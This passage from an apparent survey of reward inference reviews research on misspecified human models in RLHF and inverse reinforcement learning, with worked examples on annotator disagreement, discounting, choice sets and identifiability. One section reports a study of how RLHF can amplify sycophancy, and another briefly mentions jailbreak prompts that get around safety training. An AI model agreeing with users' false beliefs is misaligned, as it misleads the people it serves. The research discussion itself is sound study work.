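The learner puts Y first, although 60% of people prefer X to Y. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since nobody ranks Y last, but the learner would have put X first if the data had not included Z, which nobody ranks first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that annotators can have an incentive to lie. If the 60% claim to prefer Z to Y, the average for Y falls to 0.4 and the average for Z rises to 0.5, so X wins.

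They propose estimating a distribution of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged a chatbot's responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Their model detected the conflict between the two goals. When it penalised responses with widely spread values, it was much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

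However, pooled comparisons don't always reveal disagreement. If half the annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X, then every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone answered at random. Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of preferences in a varied population, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Here, such rankings would show the two groups. Recording who made each comparison would also help, because each annotator would be consistent across pairs.

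### A bias that changes sign in the fitted reward

If pooled choices don't fit the softmax, the inferred reward may not even have the same direction of bias as the group. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. They measure the annotators' bias as the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing response to a correcting one. If the softmax is correct, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. They construct a case in which the softmax is incorrect and the two numbers have opposite signs.

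In this case, responses *a* and *b* agree with the user, and *c* and *d* correct the user. The chatbot produces *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which also determine how often each pair appears. The table shows the comparisons between a response that agrees and one that corrects.

| Pair | Probability of choosing the agreeing response | Log-odds | Weight in the average | Probability under the fitted reward |
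|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *c* | 0.414 | −0.35 | 0.125 | 0.397 |
| *a* or *d* | 0.126 | −1.94 | 0.042 | 0.502 |
| *b* or *c* | 0.356 | −0.59 | 0.625 | 0.470 |
| *b* or *d* | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.208 | 0.576 |

Three of the four pairs favour correction, but *b* beats *d* so reliably that the average log-odds favour agreement (+0.316). The fitted reward still favours correction, by 0.066. The annotators' preferences form a cycle in which *b* usually beats *d*, *d* usually beats *c*, and *c* usually beats *b*. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle, so the learner infers small reward differences that fit none of these three preferences well.

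Shapira and colleagues also prove that the reward must favour agreement if the average log-odds are large enough relative to the model's error on these pairs. With a probability as extreme as the 0.98 in this example, the average error would have to be below 0.6 percentage points, and it is about 17. They chose the numbers to make the reversal happen, so the example doesn't show how common it is. Because a reversal is possible, an auditor who finds a bias in annotators' answers should check the fitted reward directly.

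### Setting β for each comparison

In the last few examples, the learner assumed one β for everyone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each comparison its own β, which is low if the answer looks like the result of a cognitive bias. In a well-known example of such a bias, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

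A language model reads each comparison and estimates the probability *D* that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The formula for β is then

β = logistic(*k*(θ − *D*))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. Suppose three annotators give the biased answer about Linda and one gives the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the learner values the biased answer more highly, by log 3 = 1.10. If the biased answers get β = 0.05 and the correct one gets β = 0.95, the learner values the correct answer more highly, by about 2.5.

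This β is no longer a parameter in a model of choice, because it depends on the answer the person gave. At the fitted values, the formula gives the correct answer a probability of 0.91 and the biased one 0.47, which add up to more than 1. The method is better understood as a way of giving suspicious answers less weight, and the size of the inferred gap has no clear meaning.

Horter and colleagues tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. They used simulated annotators, who by default preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a language model on the resulting reward. The table shows how often the model gave the correct answer after training.

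| Questions | Before training | Trained with a fixed β | Trained with a varying β |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogBias, 2,900 test questions | 42.4% | about 2% | 67.6% |
| BRU, 21 test questions | about 41% | 9–10% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the untrained model on BRU was not statistically significant. On CogBias, the method also worked when the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer half the time (82.7% correct) or five times out of six (53.5%). Fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 all failed, as expected, because they only rescale a reward that already favours the wrong answer.

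The results depend heavily on how accurately the judge detects each bias. On the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed β. On the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing its verdicts where they were systematically wrong, and chose *k* and θ using the correct answers to a separate set of questions.

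Unlike most questions about what people want, these have correct answers. If someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, a judge could call that a legitimate preference or a bias, and the method would discount the answer if the judge called it a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and argue that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. That is reasonable for the Linda problem, but much less clearly so when someone dislikes risk or waiting.

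### The wrong set of options

A learner may infer the wrong reward if it assumes a person considered options they did not, even if the person chose well from the ones they did consider. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

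Freedman and colleagues label each error about the person's options with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best option overall was available to the person, and B if it was not. The number is 1 if the robot's assumed set leaves out some of the person's options, 2 if it adds options they didn't have, and 3 if it does both. They exclude cases where the person picks an option outside the robot's assumed set, since that choice would show the robot that its assumption was wrong.

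They ran simulations on four grids with patches of lava, using six randomly generated pairs of choice sets per class on each grid. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their set. The table gives the mean regret, which here is the return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative value means the wrong assumption helped.

| Class | Was the best option available to the person? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
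|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

An assumed set that is too large can help because the extra inferences may happen to be true. Suppose Person 2 considers only AA and AB, chooses AB, and never makes mistakes. A robot that thinks Person 2 considered all four trajectories will infer that AB is also at least as good as BB, which is correct, although Person 2 never made that comparison. Swapping the person's set with the robot's assumed set turns class A2 into A1, and the gain becomes an equal loss. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the one the person considered.

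Class B3 is the most dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose Person 2 thinks they must do the same thing on both days, so they consider only AA and BB, and choose BB. If the robot assumes the choice was between BB and AB, it will infer that BB is better when AB is. A robot that assumes all four trajectories were considered makes the same mistake but also learns, correctly, that BB is better than AA. In the simulations, the median regret was zero in every class. The mean for B3 was high because of a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

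Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less so. This has a drawback under the softmax, since adding near-duplicates of an option changes the probabilities of the others. A larger set also can't help when the person has overlooked the best option. In another experiment, the person considered only routes that ended at a square called the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot's set already included every route that could be best under some reward. The robot inferred from the person's long walk through lava that lava wasn't so bad, and its regret was 0.666. Instead of enlarging its set, the robot could have asked whether the person had considered stopping short of the goal.

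## How small errors in the human model spread, and whether the model can be learned

Errors about discounting, noise and options each distort the inferred reward differently. Several researchers have looked for results that cover any error in the model of the person. Some of these results are alarming because, in theory, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can reverse what the agent does. Others suggest that small errors in the model usually lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Researchers have also studied whether a learner could infer both the reward and the model of the person from behaviour.

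### Errors that the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate describe a model of behaviour as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Let *g* be the function that describes how the person really behaves, and *f* the one that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy *g*(*R*) and settles on some reward *R*′ for which *f*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*). The model *f* is robust to misspecification with *g* under four conditions:

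- *f* and *g* differ for at least one reward.
- *f* can produce every policy that *g* produces, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- Rewards that lead to the same policy under *f* are always equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
- Whenever *f*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*), the rewards *R*′ and *R* are equivalent.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, a positive scale factor, and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's average reward unchanged. The table gives their results for the three common models.

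| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is unidentifiable even without an error |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |

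Boltzmann rationality is therefore the most robust of the three, but its guarantee covers only the best action. Suppose Person 2 makes a single choice between three plans for the plant: AB, BB and AA, with returns of 3, 1 and 0. Person 2 is lazy and picks AB 50% of the time, AA 40% and BB 10%. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that AA is 0.22 worse than AB and that BB is 1.61 worse than AB. A robot using these inferred values will correctly choose AB. But if AB were unavailable, it would choose AA over BB, even though Person 2 would prefer BB.

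Many biases violate even the weaker condition. For example, the gym member who discounts hyperbolically exercises only 27% of the time, even though exercising is the best action under their own undiscounted rewards.

A learner can also infer the wrong reward if it assumes one of the two usual noise models and the person follows the other. Suppose a person can turn left to a single option worth 1, or right into a room with five options worth 0 each. With β = 1, someone who maximises causal entropy gives the room a soft value of log 5 = 1.61 and turns right 65% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality over Q* infers that turning right is better by 0.61, so its agent will turn right too.

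### A slightly wrong discount factor

All three models are insensitive to potential shaping, since shaping a reward doesn't change the behaviour they predict. Skalse and Abate prove that no such model is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in worlds where actions make no difference to what happens next. The reason is that shaping is harmless only under the discount factor used to construct it. If the learner assumes γ₁ and the true factor is γ₂, the shaping term is

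γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is harmless under γ₂, but the last term acts as a real reward for entering *s*′. The potential Φ can be as large as we like, so this reward can be large even if the two discount factors are nearly equal.

For example, suppose a person gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins in B and has a discount factor of 0.91, while the learner assumes 0.90. At 0.90, a reward of 1.01 for each step that begins in B explains the person's choices exactly. So does a shaped version of that reward, with a potential of 0 for A and 200 for B.

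| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 180 |
| B to B | 1.01 | −18.99 |
| B to A | 1.01 | −198.99 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, moving from A to B and staying there has a return of 9.1 under both rewards. With 0.91, the return is 10.2 under the plain reward and −12.0 under the shaped one. Staying in A forever has a return of 0, so an agent with the shaped reward and the correct discount factor of 0.91 would never leave A.

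An agent that stays in the same world and keeps the learner's wrong discount factor still takes the person's most likely action in every state, whichever of the two rewards it has. Problems arise when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the reward in another environment. The result also depends on which reward the learner picks from those that fit. A learner restricted to one reward per state could not represent the shaped version and would end up with an error of about 1%.

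A learner that is wrong about the transition probabilities can make a similar error. Suppose a bet pays 4 or −6 on a coin that the person wins 51% of the time, and the learner believes that the coin is fair. The bet is worth −0.9 to the person, so the learner looks for two rewards that average −0.9. Rewards of 1,000 and −1,001.8 fit as well as any other pair with that average. At the true odds, these rewards make the bet worth about +19, so an agent that had learned them and knew the odds would take the bet.

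### Measuring the distance between rewards

Two rewards that differ slightly fail a test of equivalence just as two opposite rewards do. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate suggested that nearly correct discount factors and transition probabilities would presumably lead to similar optimal policies, but they left the question open. They returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, which measures how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

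The measure removes differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies. It takes the smallest of all the versions of a reward that differ only by potential shaping and by shifts between chance outcomes, then rescales it to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the straight-line distance between their rescaled versions. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rescaled versions.

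A wrong β still causes no error on this scale. But Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed. They point out that studies of how people discount the future produce a fairly wide range of estimates, so the discount factor is hard to get exactly right.

They also consider small errors of any kind in the predicted policy. If a model's predictions change continuously with the reward, as they do for Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, keeping these errors small can't guarantee that the inferred reward is less than the maximum distance of 1 from the true reward. For example, with β = 1, a nearly indifferent person who values one option at 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can make the learner infer the opposite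 preference, and the distance between opposite preferences is 1 however weak they are.

If the person really is nearly indifferent, this mistake does them almost no harm. But a person with β = 0.01 and a difference in return of 1 makes the same choices, and the mistake does matter for them. This is a reason to measure rewards without regard to scale.

### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they too begin with a negative result. In their setup, the reward depends on a few unknown parameters θ, and the learner chooses the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred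 and true parameters.

The negative result applies to any task with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any recorded data, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. The learner's estimate of that person's reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In their illustration, an action is a number *a* between 0 and 1 with a reward of *a*^θ(1 − *a*)^(1 − θ), so people with θ near 0 prefer low actions and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. Suppose the learner sees one action, 0.99, and infers that θ is near 1. (Hong and colleagues use an action of exactly 1, but the formula then gives a reward of 0 for every θ between 0 and 1, so this example uses 0.99.) The person's θ is actually near 0, but a quirk makes actions within an interval a trillionth wide around 0.99 a billion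 times more likely than the model predicts. The person still picks an action in that interval only about once in 1,700 choices, so the model is almost right about this person overall but wrong about the one choice the learner saw.

Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it is unlikely in practice, because the person is designed to fit data that were fixed first. It also depends on having little data. With unlimited choices from the same person, nearly all the actions would follow the standard pattern, and the learner would infer a θ near 0.

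The positive result requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as θ changes, the log-probability of each action curves downwards at a rate of at least some constant *c*, so the probability cannot fall and then rise again. For example, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla.

With unlimited data, the argument takes three steps.

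1. Under this assumption, the learner's loss curves upwards at a rate of at least *c*. Moving from the best fit θ̃ to the true parameters θ* therefore raises the loss by at least (*c*/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
2. At θ*, the loss exceeds the lowest value that any model could reach by exactly the divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. The rise in the first step can't be larger than that.
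3. Combining the two gives ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × divergence.

The divergence here is an average over the states the person visits, so errors about states the person never visits don't count. Hong and colleagues make the assumption for both the person and the learner's model, but this version of the argument requires it only for the learner's model.

The bound can still be loose. In a softmax choice between two options, the curvature is *p*(1 − *p*), which is small when the choice is nearly certain. The value of 2/*c* is 44 if the returns can differ by as much as 3, and about 810 if they can differ by as much as 6. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself for people who discount too steeply, and give a similar bound for people with wrong beliefs about the world. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the discounting bound is 500. This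 is too loose to be useful, because guessing evenly among the five actions would have a cross-entropy of only 1.6.

Log-concavity can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine cells where going up is the best first move only if θ is below 4 or above 6. The log-probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as θ grows, so a learner that often sees the person go up can't tell whether θ is low or high.

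### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues then tested how the two errors are related in practice. In three small grids, the learner inferred the reward for reaching a goal. A closer stopping place was worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or discounted too steeply. In a spacecraft-landing game, the learner inferred the location of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. In each case, the error in the reward grew with the divergence, and a small divergence never led to a large error.

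A test with real behaviour used recordings of ten people playing the landing game and a program trained to imitate them. The people often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The learner's model of the pilot was a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation program. As the share of the imitation program rose, the error in the inferred location fell.

This result is encouraging, but the test was favourable. The learner had to infer only a single number, so very different rewards were unlikely to fit the same behaviour. Each improvement also moved the model directly towards the program that generated the data. A researcher who adds biases to a model one at a time may not see such steady improvement, because two errors can partly cancel, and correcting only one of them can then make the inference worse.

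### Why the conclusions differ

The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they measure errors in the reward differently. The table applies both measures to a choice between two options.

| True difference in return | Inferred difference | Skalse and Abate's distance (0 to 1) | Hong and colleagues' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

In a later paper, Skalse and Abate object to the squared error because it can be very small for two rewards that rank every policy in opposite orders, and very large for two that rank all policies the same way. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist and list them as future work.

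The other difference is which rewards the learner may infer. Skalse and Abate's strongest results allow any reward function, including one with a potential of 200 for B. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of parameters fits best, which rules out such alternatives. They treat identifying the reward as a separate problem. Skalse and Abate reply that the assumption of a single best fit fails in most real cases.

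Both sets of results can be true, because one concerns what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, and the other concerns what happens when the possible rewards are few and well chosen. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still allowed. That is a serious condition, because a learner with one reward per state is safe from the shaped reward in the example above but can't represent Person 2.

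### Biased people under the right and the wrong model

While Hong and colleagues varied the size of an error, the earlier *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared different kinds. Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control and noisy choice. They created each one by changing one part of the equation that computes the value of a state. They used simulations because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward, and asking people for their reward function would require another model of how they answer.

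Chan and colleagues tested learners in 20 random worlds with ten states each, where they had to infer which of 64 possible rewards a simulated person had. Each learner was scored by the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and guessing evenly scores log 64 = 4.16. A learner with the right model of the person's bias did well, but one that treated everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 did much worse, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. This can happen because a wrong model can make the learner confident in a wrong answer. If it gives the true reward a probability of 0.001, for example, it scores 6.9.

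One example is a short-sighted person in a five-by-five grid with holes and two rewarding cells. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they walk to the closer reward without seeing that they could reach the other. A Boltzmann-rational person would take this route only if the closer reward were not much smaller than the distant one. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational therefore infers that the two rewards are similar, even if the distant one is far larger.

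However, short-sightedness can make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly. In another case on the same grid, a person who plans perfectly always takes a detour to the larger reward, so their route doesn't show whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1, and otherwise takes the detour. In a simulated driving task, a learner with the right model identified the driver's reward much better when the driver planned three steps ahead than when they planned seven. With seven steps, the driver merged between the same two cars whatever the reward was, and the learner did barely better than guessing.

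An inexact model of human bias can still improve reward inference. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that modelled a person's limited planning horizon as steep discounting also did better.

Part of the harm may come from the high β rather than the missing bias. Repeating the comparison with a fitted β, as in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, would show how much of the harm remains.

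### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the model of the person cannot be learned from the same behaviour as the reward without further assumptions. They describe a person as a planner *p*, which contains all of the person's biases, applied to a reward *R*. Their argument has five steps.

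1. Suppose an observer knows everything that the person would do in any situation. The observer then knows the policy π, and knows that *p*(*R*) = π, but does not see *p* or *R* separately.
2. Many pairs of planner and reward fit any policy. In fact, every reward fits if the planner ignores the reward and simply does what the person does. So behaviour alone says nothing about *R*.
3. Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Here, that means the pair with the shortest description as a computer program.
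4. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as possible. The planner that ignores the reward, together with a reward of 0, requires only a description of π and a few extra lines. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward produces π, so the pair itself contains a description of π.
5. The true pair is probably longer. It specifies π and also which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, and this second piece of information isn't in π.

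The pairs can be very different. For example, a hyperbolic discounter buys a gym membership 73% of the time and uses it 27% of the time, and each row of the table reproduces both probabilities exactly.

| Planner | Reward | Is exercise good for this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with hyperbolic discounting | −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, +30 for the benefits | Yes |
| Softmax with exponential discounting | +1 for buying, −1 for exercise and its benefits together | No |
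| Softmax on immediate reward, but favouring the worse option | −1 for buying, +1 for exercising | Yes |
| Habit, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It makes no difference |

The third row illustrates a general problem. For any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back before choosing actions, which produces the same behaviour. The new pair takes only slightly longer to describe, so simplicity gives little reason to think that people pursue their goals instead of systematically defeating them.

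How small the difference is depends on details that the argument leaves open. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's probability, a reversal that adds ten bits makes the reversed pair about a thousand times less probable. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and there is no neutral way to choose one. The fifth step is a plausibility argument, since nobody can write out the true pair and measure its length. Still, the fourth step is enough to show that a preference for simplicity can't be relied on to find the right pair.

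### Learning the planner with extra assumptions

The argument does not rule out learners that make further assumptions about the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested two such assumptions on simulated people in grid worlds in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They modeled the planner as a neural network that could learn many kinds of bias.

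In one version, the learner first watched the person perform tasks with known rewards. It fitted the planner to that behaviour and then used it to infer the rewards in other tasks. This would work for the gym member if they planned in the same way everywhere. For example, choices between $100 today and $110 tomorrow could reveal hyperbolic discounting and rule out the second row of the table. But the method needs tasks with known rewards, and it assumes that people are as short-sighted about exercise as they are about money.

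In the other version, the learner assumed the person was close to optimal. It started with a planner trained on optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the reward together. The assumption of near-optimality rules out the habit and the reversed planner. It doesn't help with the gym member, because it favours the second row, in which the person makes no systematic mistake and dislikes exercise.

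Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the lost accuracy outweighed the gain. Chan and colleagues cite this limited benefit as a reason for using exact planning in their own study, which shows how much a perfect model of the person would help.

A narrower assumption is that people plan sensibly but stop early. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assume that a person runs a known planning algorithm for a limited number of steps. The learner infers this number, the budget, together with the person's goal. Their model matched or outperformed the softmax at inferring destinations from routes, interpreting what speakers meant, and predicting moves in human chess games. In chess, stronger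 players had larger inferred budgets. A limited budget can also explain why a player misses wins that require looking many moves ahead but finds those that require only a few, a pattern the softmax has trouble explaining.

A person's planning budget is easier to infer when their goal is known, as with chess players, who usually want to win. The short-sighted gym customer's 27% chance of buying a membership fits either a budget of two steps and a price of 1, or full planning and a cost of 15 for buying. To separate the two, the learner could offer the same person a class whose benefits arrive during the exercise. With a budget of two steps, the person would foresee the benefits when deciding, value the purchase at 13, and almost always buy. With full planning, they would still buy only 27% of the time. Varied tasks can therefore reveal a budget if the person's goal and budget stay the same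 across tasks.

### People who are still learning

People's behaviour can also change because they are discovering what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several film genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommendation system would misread the early choices if it treated them as settled preferences. The paper studies what an observer can infer from the person's actions alone, when the person also sees the rewards.

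In the first of two models of the person, the person's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then find the best action by assuming that whatever the person did last is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. But no method can reliably recover the rest of the reward. For example, someone who always watches thrillers may like comedies almost as much or not at all.

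In the second model, the person chooses by a softmax over their current estimate of the rewards, and the estimate gradually approaches the truth. The observer can count how often the person has taken each action and invert the softmax, as if the estimate had never changed. Suppose the true difference in reward between thrillers and comedies is 1, β = 1, and the person's estimate of the difference at choice *t* is 1 − 1/√*t*. Ignoring sampling error, the observer infers a difference of 0.81 after 100 choices and 0.98 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as long as no action becomes too rare.

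As with noisy comparisons, the observer learns from the person's mistakes, and a person who stops making them reveals only which option they like best. The proof also assumes that the observer knows β and that the person's estimates approach the truth. Someone who gave up on comedies after one bad film would violate the second assumption, and the observer would infer a dislike that more experience might have corrected.
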